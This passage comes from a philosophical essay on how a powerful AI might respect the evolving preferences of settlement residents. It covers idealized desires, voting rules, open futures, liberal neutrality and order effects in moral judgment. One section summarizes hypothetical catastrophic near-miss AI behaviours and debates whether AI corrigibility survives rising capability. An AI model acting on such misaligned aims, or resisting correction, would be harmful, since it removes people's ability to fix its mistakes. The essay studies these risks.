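So no fact singles out one procedure, though facts do exclude many of them. This matters less for real people than for the theory Carlsmith was criticizing, which needs a procedure whose result *makes* something valuable, so that any arbitrary choice in the procedure carries over into the value. Carlsmith explicitly excludes from his worry the processes that people might actually run with limited resources, and the search for one that they would trust more than their present judgment. The settlement's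 AI needs only a process of that kind. The library doesn't have to define what is good for the widower, as long as he is likely to decide better with it than without it. Unlike Carlsmith's galaxy-sized giant, he will also remain human, so his daughter can still argue with him about what he concludes. His position is worse in one respect, because the giant eventually learns everything, while he will read perhaps forty books, and the choice of those books matters a great deal.

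### From influencing values to setting a standard

Even if the critics are right that the AI must choose a form, that the form affects the widower's values, and that no fact picks out a single form, it doesn't follow that the AI has chosen an idealization. The climate of the valley where it puts the settlement may also affect people's values, but a climate is not a rule about whose preferences count. If the AI stocks the library and gives the widower the drug as soon as he asks for it, the AI is acting on his present preferences, even if the books influenced his request.

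The AI sets a standard only when it withholds the drug until he has spent two years in the library. The critics' conclusion therefore applies to the waiting period, and it applies to the library only because the AI has decided to wait for the result of his time there. The AI could avoid the conclusion by handing over the drug on request, but few defenders of process-based kindness would want that, since the proposal is meant to protect people from requests they would regret.

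A powerful AI can also predict the effects of its choices better than a human librarian can. Suppose it can predict that one set of memoirs will lead the widower to refuse the drug and another will lead him to take it. Choosing the memoirs then comes very close to choosing his answer. Sobel's blind tasting suggests a partial remedy, in which the AI selects books for their accuracy without predicting how they would affect him. It would still be using accuracy as a standard, but it couldn't choose books to get the answer it preferred. However, it also wouldn't foresee that one of the memoirs would drive him to despair.

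### Whether the target is narrow

If the AI must set some standard, it matters how many possible standards would be tolerable. Soares and Yudkowsky think very few would. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI does pick up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", and list ways it might act on it. The AI might grant every wish within some energy budget, until somebody wishes for humanity to be destroyed. It might keep people apart to stop them killing one another, and let all but the most cautious ruin their own lives with foolish wishes. It might satisfy people's spite along with their love, or govern them forever by the values of the 2020s. It might let them change, but nudge the changes towards its own odd tastes. It might count nearly all living things equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous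 animals. Or it might digitize everyone and leave them alone in a simulation, where the first to master the system becomes dictator until the stars burn out.

Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They infer that caring about people in the right way is a small target and that an AI that narrowly misses it will probably cause a catastrophe. They say that even an AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might give people the same best day over and over.

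A defender of process-based kindness can answer that the AI doesn't have to get things right the first time. It can ask people what they think of an arrangement and drop whatever they reject. This would deal with several items on the list. People would say so if they had outgrown the values of the 2020s, hated living apart from their families, or were tired of the same best day by the third or fourth time.

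Asking people what they think wouldn't prevent every failure. Nobody can object after a wish has destroyed humanity, so the AI must refuse some wishes before it knows what people think of the refusal. A dictator can stop others from complaining, so the AI has to protect the residents from each other. If the AI gently steers people towards its own tastes, they may not notice anything to reject. An AI that has mistaken nematodes for people would consult the wrong population, or at least give the 1,000 residents very few of the votes. Asking works only after the AI has decided whom to ask, kept them safe and put off anything irreversible. Those decisions are also a standard, but a much shorter one than a full account of what people should want.

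Carlsmith makes a related reply to the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argues that an AI's motives have to be exactly right only if it is going to optimize the future very hard without accepting correction. An AI that follows instructions and reliably refuses to go rogue can have stranger motives and still be safe, much as an image classifier can be useful without agreeing with humans about every picture. Soares and Yudkowsky agree that an AI's willingness to let humans fix its mistakes matters much more than whether it starts with the right notion of what people are trying to do, but they doubt that this willingness would survive as the AI became more capable. Carlsmith is more hopeful, but mainly about AIs of intermediate ability that work for humans, and he thinks it extremely dangerous to depend on the good conduct of strange minds smarter than ourselves.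 The settlement's residents do depend on such conduct, so the reply helps them only if their AI wants to be corrected.

A near miss can be catastrophic only if the AI is badly wrong about at least one outcome that it can bring about. Suppose the AI estimates how good each possible outcome would be for the residents, is never wrong by more than ε, and chooses the outcome with the highest estimate. At worst, it has overrated that outcome by ε and underrated the best one by ε, so the residents lose at most 2ε, which is little if ε is small. But a powerful AI can bring about many outcomes unlike anything people have experienced, and its estimates of those may be wildly wrong even if its estimates for ordinary life are excellent. The AI that ignores novelty might judge any normal week well and still be badly wrong about a plan to repeat the same Tuesday a million times. If it describes such a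 plan to the residents before carrying it out, they can tell it that it is wrong.

### How many objections to allow

An AI that drops whatever people reject also has to decide when their rejection counts, because the widower may object to different things at different times. Kanwal and Tran describe work by Carroll and colleagues on AIs whose actions change the preferences they are supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues found that each of the usual ways of aligning an AI favours some moment in a person's life. Learning from demonstrations favours the preferences people had when they gave the demonstrations, while training on human ratings favours what people think after they have dealt with the AI.

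To avoid favouring any moment, Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule under which the AI may do something only if every set of preferences in the model ranks it at least as high as doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect that it would often be the only option the rule recommends in real situations. In the settlement, doing nothing presumably means not making the drug. If any version of the widower would regret taking the drug, then under the rule the AI may never make it, even though he asks for it every day.

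Letting the widower's final preferences decide has the opposite fault. Kanwal and Tran propose, as one of several limits on an AI, that people should still endorse what happened to them when they look back with the preferences they have at the end. On its own, this limit would easily permit the drug, since a man who is content with everything is also content with having taken it. Their other limits include one on manipulation, and an AI would need something like it to know which of the widower's approvals to trust. The more moments at which he can object, the fewer procedures remain acceptable, and the AI has to choose how many such moments to give him.

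### What would show the acceptable set to be wide

The number of acceptable procedures depends partly on people, so the AI could investigate it. Suppose it has no strong reason to prefer a waiting period of three months to one of a year. It could tell all 1,000 residents about the experiment, give half the shorter period and half the longer, and split them between two different libraries in the same way. Some years later it could ask each group what they want and whether they could accept the other group's arrangements and conclusions.

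If most people in both groups said yes, that would be evidence that the set of acceptable procedures is wide, even if the groups had come to want quite different things. Similarly, people who grew up in Norway and people who grew up in Portugal care about somewhat different things, but they don't usually think the others' upbringing ruined them. The set would look narrow if a change of library produced people whose aims the other group found horrifying, or if each group thought the other had lost something essential.

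The AI should also ask people beforehand, because someone who has read the egoist's novel will probably approve of having read it. It could describe a dozen arrangements to the residents, along with the kind of people each would probably produce, and see how many they reject immediately. Their answers would have limits too, since people often dislike the idea of changes they later value. But an arrangement they accept both before and after has passed a harder test than one they accept only after. Letting the residents design arrangements themselves would add candidates but no new way to judge them.

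Carlsmith gives one reason to expect some agreement. Even if his possible idealized selves disagree about a lot, hardly any of them would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. People with quite different values can often agree about what would be terrible. Such agreement helps less with Soares and Yudkowsky's examples, because most of them begin with something people might well ask for, such as having their wishes granted or being left alone, and go wrong only later.

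The acceptable set is probably also larger for some decisions than for others. If the residents dislike the library, they can ask for different books next week, so dozens of libraries would do. Far fewer procedures would be good enough to decide whether to scan everyone's brain and dispose of the bodies, because people who came to regret that decision couldn't get their bodies back.

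## The view that people can set the terms themselves

On the intermediate position, the AI starts with a standard, but the standard can be thin. An AI with a thin standard would tell the widower little more than how to get the rules changed and leave the rest to the residents, whereas one with a thick standard would tell him what he would want if he were calm and well informed.

Before the AI builds anything, it could ask all 1,000 people how they would like to think things over, for how long and with whose help. If a critic then asks why the settlement favours calm judgments over emotional ones, the AI can answer that the residents wanted it that way.

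### Asking people which procedure they want

Carlsmith thinks no fact about the world picks out the right idealization, so he considers whether a person's own attitudes towards idealization could do so. He finds the idea attractive but thinks it has several problems.

One problem with this view is that people are as divided about procedures as about everything else. During the day the widower thinks nobody should take such a drug within a year of a death, but at three in the morning he thinks that anyone who makes him wait has no idea what they are doing to him. Carlsmith doubts some philosophers' hope that each of us is already following a plan for working out our values, which an idealization would only have to carry out. Few people have an explicit plan, and what they would do in a given situation may depend on the weather, their breakfast, or which books they read first. If you ask them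 which situation best represents their plan, their answer may depend on the same accidents.

It is also unclear why views about procedure should outrank other attitudes. Carlsmith imagines Harriet, who would enjoy seeing a colleague fail but wishes she wouldn't. Most of us side with her wish, but both are desires, and the wish doesn't obviously have more authority just because it is about the other desire. The widower believes in waiting a year but longs for relief. If the AI asks him only about procedure and then enforces his answer, it puts his belief above his longing.

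Carlsmith's third worry is that people's present views about procedure become infallible, because people use them to judge everything else but never judge the views themselves. In practice, people do judge them. Someone who learns that her favourite method of moral reasoning would make her give up a cherished value may decide the method is wrong. Other people would choose methods that lock in their beliefs early and never let them find out they were wrong. For example, one of the residents might ask the AI to remove every book that could shake his faith. The AI will be inclined to reply that he wouldn't want this if he thought about it more.

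That reply is circular because it appeals to his idealized attitudes. The right idealization is now the one he would choose if he were idealized, and the AI still doesn't know how to idealize him. The AI could require only self-ratification, meaning that the values a procedure produces approve of that procedure. Carlsmith thinks this is far too easy to achieve. Anyone able to brainwash you into wanting nothing but paperclips could probably also make you remember the brainwashing as a moment of insight. In the settlement, a censored library would pass, because a man who has never met a serious objection to his faith will be glad he was spared one. An uncensored library could pass too, because readers who lost their faith there would be glad to know better. Mixing present attitudes with idealized ones doesn't obviously help, since Carlsmith sees no principled way to choose the mixture.

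The settlement's AI needs only a tolerable starting point, so these problems matter less. If the widower gives a foolish answer, he can give a different one next month. The worry about infallibility then largely goes away, because residents who dislike a procedure's effects on them can amend it. The other two problems remain, because the AI still has to decide tonight how to treat a man whose answers at noon and at three in the morning conflict.

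Carlsmith's conclusion suits the intermediate position fairly well. He stops looking for a version of himself with final authority and treats his possible selves as advisers, whom he can trust to different degrees. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self and become someone else. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing, and the residents could treat the result of a long reflection as advice. But they could also choose before reflecting. The AI could hardly justify making them wait to discover what they really value if part of the answer doesn't exist until they decide.

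### Voting on how to vote

Residents can set some terms individually, such as which books to read, but other terms affect other people. The widower's daughter, for example, has a stake in whether he stops minding when she is unhappy, so she may want a common rule about how long people must wait before permanently altering their minds.

Suppose 400 residents want no wait, 350 want ten years, and 250 want one year. One year is the second choice of both larger groups, and the 250 would rather have ten years than none. The result depends on how they vote:

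| Voting rule | Wait it selects | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices wins | None | 400, against 350 and 250 |
| Run-off between the two leading options | Ten years | 600 to 400 |
| The option that beats every other one-to-one | One year | 600 to 400 against none, 650 to 350 against ten years |

All three rules are respectable, so the residents vote on which to use. If everyone backs whichever rule delivers the wait they want, they divide as before, and each voting rule selects itself. When only first choices are counted, that rule wins with 400 votes. A run-off picks the run-off by 600 to 400, and one-to-one contests pick one-to-one contests. Voting on how to hold the second vote would only repeat the pattern. Carlsmith makes the same comparison, describing a group that can't agree on the best voting procedure and is told to vote on it using the best procedure. A rule's selecting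 itself therefore proves little, since all three rules do so and each gives a different result.

If people vote on the terms of their reflection, they need a voting rule, and voting on that rule would require another. Somebody has to end this regress, and at the start only the AI can. When the AI picks a voting rule, it also settles whether the widower waits ten years, one year or not at all, and it can probably predict which.

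Real groups often do better than this, because people care about more than getting their way on a single question. The residents might agree on a voting rule before they know which questions will come up. Carlsmith observes that people who are unsure how to vote can still be unanimous in rejecting a procedure under which everyone loses horribly. The AI could therefore start with any rule that nearly everyone finds bearable and invite people to replace it. It would still have to decide who may vote on the replacement, including whether the fifteen-year-olds may.

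Letting people replace the terms also causes a problem. Imagine that 600 residents vote to make the ten-year wait permanent and to ban any further vote on it. If the AI refuses, it has imposed a term they can't change, which is that their terms must stay open to change. If it agrees, today's majority has decided for the other 400, for its own later selves, and for children who haven't been born. Refusing seems better because it lets people correct mistakes, but the AI may then be overruling residents who sincerely want a settled way of life more than the chance to revise it.

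### Keeping a child's future open

Parents have a similar problem, since they have to raise a child before the child can say how it wants to be raised. The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. *Re-defining an Open Future* (Murdoch, 2014) explains that Feinberg was interested in adult rights that a child can't use yet, such as the free exercise of religion. Adults hold these rights in trust until the child is mature enough to use them, but they can also violate them in advance. Feinberg's example was a two-month-old baby's right to walk down the pavement, which somebody could violate now by cutting off the baby's legs.

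Feinberg applied the idea to Amish parents who refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, at thirteen or fourteen, although Wisconsin required attendance until sixteen. The United States Supreme Court sided with the parents. Chief Justice Burger wrote that if the state insisted on two more years of school, it would largely influence, if not determine, the child's religious future. Feinberg thought this missed the point, because the state would be requiring school so that the child could eventually determine that future. Burger saw school as the critics see the settlement's library, as one more influence competing with the others, while Feinberg thought school enables a child to choose among influences.

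Feinberg also saw the obvious objection that a grown child needs a self to determine her own life, and she can't have made that self from nothing. Her parents can't simply serve her own good either, because her good depends partly on which interests they decide to develop. Feinberg answered that a child has a temperament from the beginning and contributes more to her own character as it develops, so at each stage an earlier self helps to make the next one.

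This answer shows how someone can gradually become self-determining, but it doesn't remove the parents' influence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, the philosopher Claudia Mills argued in 2003 that parents can't avoid steering their children. Whether a future looks open also depends on who is looking. An outsider notices that an Amish child is unlikely to become a doctor or a scientist, while the child's parents see a choice of farming, blacksmithing and woodworking. Mills would rather describe options as encouraged or inhibited than as open or closed, because parents who encourage one thing have to shut off others. For example, a girl who practises the violin every afternoon from age four can't spend those afternoons at the swimming pool.

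An open future must require more than living by values you endorse, so the parents can't show that they gave their daughter one by pointing out that she now approves of her upbringing. Ebels-Duggan notes in *Featured Philosop-her* that Amish parents want this too, and that they succeed only if their children come to live by Amish values of their own accord. On her reading of Feinberg, the child must also be able to take other ways of life seriously as options for herself. The AI could use this test, which is harder to pass than self-ratification. A resident who has read three books about monasteries might still fail it if he has never met a monk and can't imagine becoming one.

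It is much less clear how many ways of life have to seem like real options. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, argues that Feinberg's reasoning, followed consistently, would require a maximally open future, which is absurd. Millum imagines a father, Graeme, whose local sect admits only people baptized as infants. The church leader offers to baptize his baby daughter at home for free, and Graeme refuses. He has permanently closed an option for her, but he doesn't seem to have wronged her. In another example, Shamina takes a better job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. She doesn't seem to have wronged him either.

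A right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible. But then someone has to say which options matter, and the idea of an open future doesn't settle that. In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) concludes that there is no compelling argument for a distinct right of this kind and that talk of one obscures the considerations that do matter. The intermediate position has the same problem. The AI can't keep every option open for the residents, any more than Graeme can for his daughter, and the aim of letting people choose doesn't determine which options to keep.

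Millum also argues that changing what somebody wants isn't wrong in itself, even when that person is an adult. Whether it is wrong depends on how the change comes about. It would usually be wrong to hypnotize a man without his consent so that he stopped wanting whisky, but it wouldn't be wrong to explain the evidence linking heavy drinking to cancer, although he might stop wanting whisky either way. So the AI can influence the residents without wronging them, as long as it uses means like explaining evidence rather than means like hypnosis.

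The residents also have an advantage over children, because they arrive as adults with settled characters and the AI can ask them what they want. But anyone born in the settlement will grow up with its library and its assistant, and will later vote on them with values they helped to form. In sixty or seventy years, few voters will remember living any other way. The first generation's approval is better evidence than any that comes later, because its members can compare the AI's arrangement with something else.

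### Whether unequal effects amount to a standard

If every upbringing favours some ways of life over others, then every settlement does too. Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether this makes a government partisan. Many liberals think the state should be neutral between people's ideas of what makes a life worth living. Critics reply that a liberal state is biased towards individualistic lives. *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (Kymlicka, 1989) argues that these critics have misread liberal theory. Whether a government counts as partisan depends largely on what has to be neutral.

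Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* distinguishes three kinds of neutrality. Neutrality of justification concerns the state's intentions in adopting a policy, neutrality of effect concerns the effects it can expect the policy to have, and neutrality of treatment, which Patten proposes, concerns the policy itself. The ten-year wait before anyone permanently alters their mind can pass or fail each of these tests separately.

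A policy violates neutrality of justification if its fundamental reason is a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good. The ten-year wait is neutral in this sense if the AI adopts it because permanent changes are hard to undo and people sometimes misunderstand what they are asking for, but not if the AI adopts it because it thinks a life of chemical contentment is shallow. The widower would wait just as long in either case and might never learn the AI's actual reason.

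Patten objects that this kind of neutrality permits too much. A government might establish the majority's church because this strengthens the state's authority, without taking a view on whether the religion is true. Its justification would be neutral, but most people would call the policy plain favouritism. Similarly, the AI might impose the wait because people with unaltered minds are easier to predict. It would then have no opinion about contentment, but the widower would have little reason to feel that it had respected him.

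Lowry (2011) reports a related point from the philosopher Michael Pendlebury in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*. When a policy disadvantages a group, its members can reasonably give the policy's justification less weight, even if that justification is neutral. A resident who never wanted to alter her mind may be entirely convinced by the argument that permanent changes are hard to undo. The widower, who would endure ten years of grief because of the rule, can reasonably ask for a better argument. So a rule's effects can matter even to people whose stated view is that only its justification matters.

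Neutrality of effect is much more demanding. A policy violates it by making some conception of the good more or less successful than it would be under a suitable baseline, unless other policies make up the difference. Patten, adapting an idea from Joseph Raz, a leading critic of neutrality, measures success by how many people hold a conception and how easily they can live by it. The ten-year wait makes permanent contentment less successful on both measures, since an eighty-year-old who wants it may die first and some younger people will lose interest while they wait. Having no wait also violates neutrality of effect, but by favoring contentment. People could take the drug on a bad afternoon, and since hardly anyone who took it would want to go back, the number of contented residents would mostly go up.

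If any unequal effect counted as choosing a standard, then adopting any rule would count, and so would having no rule. The critics of process-based kindness would be right, but only because their charge would apply to any conduct. Patten notes that even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive, and that liberals don't think they owe those ways of life compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* records that defenders of neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, although Steven Wall has argued that they do so too quickly.

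Patten's alternative compares how the state treats different ways of life, instead of how well each one does. A philanthropist can give two good causes equal amounts of money, or the amounts that would make them equally successful, and these usually aren't the same. Suppose a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Hundreds of people want softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers never have enough players for a game. The town has still treated the two sports equally. Taxing the goods one way of life needs at 25% and the goods another needs at 15% would be unequal treatment, even if nobody changed how they lived because of it.

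By this test, the wait has to cover more than the contentment drug. If the widower must wait ten years for permanent contentment while his neighbour can have a permanently better memory next week, the AI is treating their wishes unequally. The wait should also cover commitments in the opposite direction. The neighbour, certain that she never wants to be content regardless of what happens to her, might ask the AI to make it impossible for her ever to take the drug. That would also be permanent, so she should wait ten years too. The rule would then slow down permanent decisions of every kind without favouring altered or unaltered minds.

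But comparing inputs requires a view about which inputs are alike. Religious conversion and having a child can both change someone's mind for life, but hardly anyone would make people wait ten years for either. The AI might reply that the drug works directly on the brain, or that converts can lapse. Either reply might be good, but it would depend on the AI's own judgment about which differences matter. De Vries (2020) rejects this kind of neutrality more generally, arguing that it fails to respect people's moral equality whether it equalizes resources or welfare. De Vries accepts neutrality by lottery, but only under more limited conditions.

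Patten bases neutrality on a value that is not itself neutral, which is that people should have a fair opportunity to live by the conception of the good they actually hold. This is why Patten's state owes nothing to conceptions that are hostile to other people's self-determination, and why its reason to be neutral can be outweighed. An AI could adopt much the same value as its thin standard. It would then have grounds for refusing a resident who wished to rule over the others, without needing a theory of what he ought to want instead.

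So unequal effects don't by themselves show that the AI has chosen what people should want. Unequal treatment comes much closer to showing it, as does a rule whose real purpose is to discourage a way of life the AI dislikes. But Patten's value also counts against the ten-year wait, because the widower actually wants the drug, at least tonight.

### Why correct anyone's wishes

Enoch would ask why the AI doesn't simply give the person what he wants. The comparison with a watch battery was part of a dilemma for people who believe that our desires make things good for us. If they go by actual desires, they have a clear reason to, but they get absurd results, since people desperately want marriages that will make them miserable. If they go by idealized desires, they get better results, but according to Enoch their view gives them no reason to idealize. A thin standard faces the same challenge,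 because its authority comes from what people want, yet an AI that follows it doesn't simply give them that.

As Sobel recounts, Enoch also considered three other rationales. One is that idealized desires give more plausible answers. Enoch replies that countless theories could be built to give those answers, so a good one needs something else in its favour. Another is that we already trust a desire more after imagining its object vividly. Enoch finds this insufficient because he thinks we do so on the assumption, perhaps wrongly, that we are getting a better view of values that exist independently of us. He grants that his argument does not apply to anyone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel considers this a large concession, since many prominent defenders of idealization were proposing such a revision.

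Sobel argues that idealizing gives people an accurate picture of their options. He also finds it odd to accuse the theory's defenders of rigging it to reach answers they already believe. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, and someone trying to rig the theory would be unlikely to choose a method whose answers are so hard to predict.

They also disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Enoch thinks that only actual desires connect a person's good to who she is, so anyone who departs from them must justify doing so. Sobel replies that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. A visitor who asks the locals where to eat doesn't worry that their answer will give her someone else's desires. On Enoch's version, all of a person's actual desires would count, including those she disowns, so Harriet's spite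 would help determine what is good for her. Sobel's argument is stronger, at least about information. The AI can tell the widower that the drug's effect is permanent before it treats his request as final, and it doesn't need a residents' vote to justify telling him.

But accurate information settles fewer cases than it might seem to. Carlsmith lists eight people who appear to be wrong about what they want, and thinks only one of them, the man with the robot puppy, is straightforwardly mistaken about the facts. Harriet knows all about her colleague. Another woman on the list cares passionately about a cause because she wants to impress a friend, and would drop it if she realized this. Helping either woman involves siding with one part of her against another, and the AI can't learn how to do that from an accurate picture of the options.

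It does justify some of the widower's wait. He is choosing between life on the drug and life without it, and two months after his wife's death he probably has a poor idea of what life without it will be like. After a year or two he will know much more. By the ninth year he will be learning little that bears on the decision, so the AI can't defend the rest of the wait as a way of informing him. If he still has to wait, it will be because his neighbours voted for the wait, or because he asked the AI one morning to hold him to it.

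## Does the order of learning and discussion change where people end up?

However long the widower has to wait, he will read and talk to people in some order. If every order led him to the same decision about the drug, the AI could leave the order to chance. But if the order can change his decision, an AI that follows his considered view is partly following whatever he happened to come across first.

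### Trying one life after another

Philosophers met this problem long before Carlsmith, when they asked what a fully informed person would want. David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that making someone fully informed would mean altering their mind, and that different alterations might leave them with different desires. The alterations could differ, for example, in the order in which the person learns things.

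Sobel made a more specific argument in 1994. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, traces it to two claims: you can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. A woman who has spent thirty years in a silent monastery can't then find out what a noisy household is like for someone who has never thought about silence. If she had started with the household, she would have had the same trouble with the monastery.

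Sobel thought the most plausible remedy was amnesia. An ideal adviser would live one life, forget it, live the next as if it were the only one, and get all the memories back at the end. Having lived in the monastery would then not affect how the adviser experienced the household. But the adviser still has to compare the two lives from memory, and Sobel objected that suddenly recalling a life may be very unlike living it, particularly for someone who also remembers hundreds of others. The adviser might also go mad. Insisting on a sane adviser may not help, because perhaps anyone similar enough to you to speak for you would go mad too.

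The settlement's AI could offer the widower a small version of this. It could give him a month of contentment, erase the memory, let him think about his marriage undisturbed, and then restore the memory before he decides. He learns nothing from the month until the memory returns, and from then on it will shape how he sees his marriage.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the adviser may not be a coherent idea. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, choosing peach ice cream over liquorice leaves your tastes as they were, but choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute obtuseness means developing some sensibilities or stifling them. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so changeable that no independent personality remained to prefer one of them. Norlin thinks Rosati never quite shows that such an adviser is impossible, and he notes that her arguments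 apply only to theories that require full information. A theory that required only as much knowledge as people were capable of having might survive. The settlement requires even less of its residents, but they can still lose a sensibility early on and be unable to use it later. For example, a man who takes up solitude in his first year may judge company poorly by his fifth.

Several replies try to remove the effect of order. Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay, doubted that living a life gives you the best view of it. A heroin addict thinks heroin is an excellent idea, but Yudkowsky wouldn't want an AI to count that as a reason to give him some. He would prefer to use his current values to judge the possible experiences, including that of getting things he would only later come to want. He admitted that this mostly moves Sobel's problem to another part of the theory. It makes the order of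 the lives irrelevant, since the judge never lives any of them, but it also fixes the judge's values at the start, so the widower would be deciding about the rest of his life with the values he had two months after his wife died.

crazy88 and a co-author prefer a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. A computer simulates many versions of you, each developing along a different path, and they vote and trade with one another over what you should do. Since no version lives more than one life, no life affects how anyone experiences the next. But no member of the parliament knows what the others' lives are like from the inside, and if most paths lead to madness, a random selection of members would give the mad a majority. One reader also asked why a vote should settle disagreements within a person when nobody thinks it fully settles disagreements between people.

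The widower has no simulated selves to consult, but he can compare his view with those of 999 neighbours who have read and talked in other orders. Because they are different people, he can learn less about his own values from them than from a simulation. Still, if nearly all those who visited the contented neighbour early want the drug, and nearly all those who went late refuse it, he has some evidence that the timing of his own visit affected his view.

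*Against Utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's paper by the pseudonymous gwern, says the weak point is the demand that the judge never be wrong. Without that demand, a judge with partial information and some bias may be good enough. A reader added that if some informed versions of you recommend one life and others another, the two lives may be incomparable for you. That is close to what Gloor means by under-defined values, and it would at least spare the widower the fear that he has missed the right answer.

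### Two principles and five requests

Order can matter even to someone who has no life-changing experiences, because people revise their opinions as they go. Suppose a retired teacher in the settlement is working out when the AI should permanently alter someone's mind at that person's request. For each of five requests, she writes 1 if the AI should agree and 0 if it should refuse. Then two neighbours each suggest a principle. P is that adults may do as they like with their own minds. Q is that the AI should make permanent changes only to relieve physical pain.

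| Request | Her first judgment | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A painter wants to stop feeling envy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A man wants to lose his fear of the dark | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A woman wants to be rid of her nerve pain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The widower wants to be content for life | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A mother wants to forget her dead son | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The teacher adopts a principle if it fits at least three of the judgments she holds at the time, and then changes the others to match. P fits her judgments about the painter, the man and the woman with nerve pain, so if she hears it first, she adopts it and decides that the AI should also agree to the last two requests. Her judgments are now (1,1,1,1,1). When she then hears Q, it fits only her judgment about the woman with nerve pain, so she rejects it.

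If she hears Q first, she finds that it fits the last three requests. She adopts it, changes her mind about the painter and the man, and holds (0,0,1,0,0). P now fits only the nerve pain, so she rejects it. She has heard the same two principles and applied the same rule as when she hears P first, but she reaches different conclusions on four of the five requests, including the widower's.

This general method, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, is to adjust your judgments and principles until they agree. The teacher reaches agreement both times. She could avoid the effect of order by weighing both principles against her original judgments at once, but each fits three of them, so she would need a rule to break the tie. She ends with P if she favours whichever principle refuses fewer requests, and with Q if she favours caution about permanent changes. The rule therefore determines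 which principle she ends with, so if the AI supplied the rule, the AI chose the principle.

The problem doesn't depend on an exact tie. Suppose she is especially sure about the painter and counts that case double. P now scores four against her original judgments and Q scores three, so she would choose P without a tie-breaker if she weighed the principles together. But if she takes them one at a time, hears Q first, and still adopts any principle that scores at least three, she will adopt Q. P then scores only one, so she never adopts it, even though it fitted her original judgments better.

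She could set a stricter standard. If a principle had to fit four of her five equally weighted judgments, she would reject both P and Q in either order and keep her original opinions. But she would also never learn from a principle that conflicted with two of her judgments. It might be better for the assistant to keep a list of her first judgments. After adopting P, she could test Q against the list and find that it fitted as well as P had. She couldn't use the list to decide which principle to keep, but she would know that her confidence about the widower came from the order in which her neighbours had called.

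### Order effects among professional philosophers

The teacher is invented, so it matters whether real people behave like her. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities on pairs of moral dilemmas, varying which dilemma came first. Schwitzgebel (2011) described the question as whether philosophers' answers would be more stable than other people's. The philosophers' answers tended to be slightly less stable, though the difference was only marginally significant.

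Some of the pairs came from the trolley problem. In one version, you can save five people from a runaway vehicle by flipping a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, you save the five by pushing someone off a footbridge into the vehicle's path. Other pairs concerned luck, such as drunk driving that either kills somebody or does no harm. Others compared doing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer him yours.

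All the groups showed order effects of similar size. One dilemma in a pair was usually more sensitive to order than the other, and answers about the switch moved more than answers about the footbridge. As a result, people who saw the footbridge first were more likely to judge the two cases morally equal.

The order of the cases also influenced which general principles people accepted afterwards. One of these was the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. People who have just judged the footbridge and the switch to be equally bad have less reason to believe this. Order affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine and a principle about moral luck, but not whether they accepted a principle about acts and omissions. Among non-philosophers, order affected acceptance of only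 the last of these three principles. The order of the luck cases also affected whether philosophers accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which nobody had predicted. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore considered the evidence about principles tentative. This evidence is also the closest to the teacher's predicament, because someone who adopts a principle can apply it to new cases.

A larger study tested whether philosophers would do better. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects answered an online questionnaire. Of the philosophers, 469 had doctorates and 104 were professors who specialized in ethics. Everyone rated two trolley cases, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally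 bad). One was always the switch, and the other was either the push or a variant in which you pull a lever to drop the person through a trapdoor.

Half the participants received instructions to reflect before answering by thinking about arguments on both sides and about how they might respond to different versions or descriptions of the case. They also had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering, with no time limit after that. A philosopher who read one case about a runaway vehicle could easily guess that another was coming and allow for it.

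The questionnaire also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. Some participants read that one programme would save 200 of them, and that another had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die. Earlier research had found that people tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Path dependence covers such effects of wording as well as effects of order.

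Philosophers showed substantial effects of order and wording, no smaller than those among the other academics. The reflection instructions and the delay did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who knew the trolley problem, who said they had held a stable opinion before the study, or who considered themselves experts on these issues.

Schwitzgebel (2015) acknowledged that two critiques of this research, published in *Synthese*, made valuable points, but he thought both had clear replies. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later research has confirmed the order effects among philosophers. Other studies that Schwitzgebel and Cushman review suggest that expertise does not protect people reliably. In one, intelligence analysts were more influenced than college students by the wording of the disease scenario. Philosophers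 do better than other people on short mathematical puzzles that invite a wrong answer, so they may be unusually good at catching some mistakes but no better at resisting order effects.

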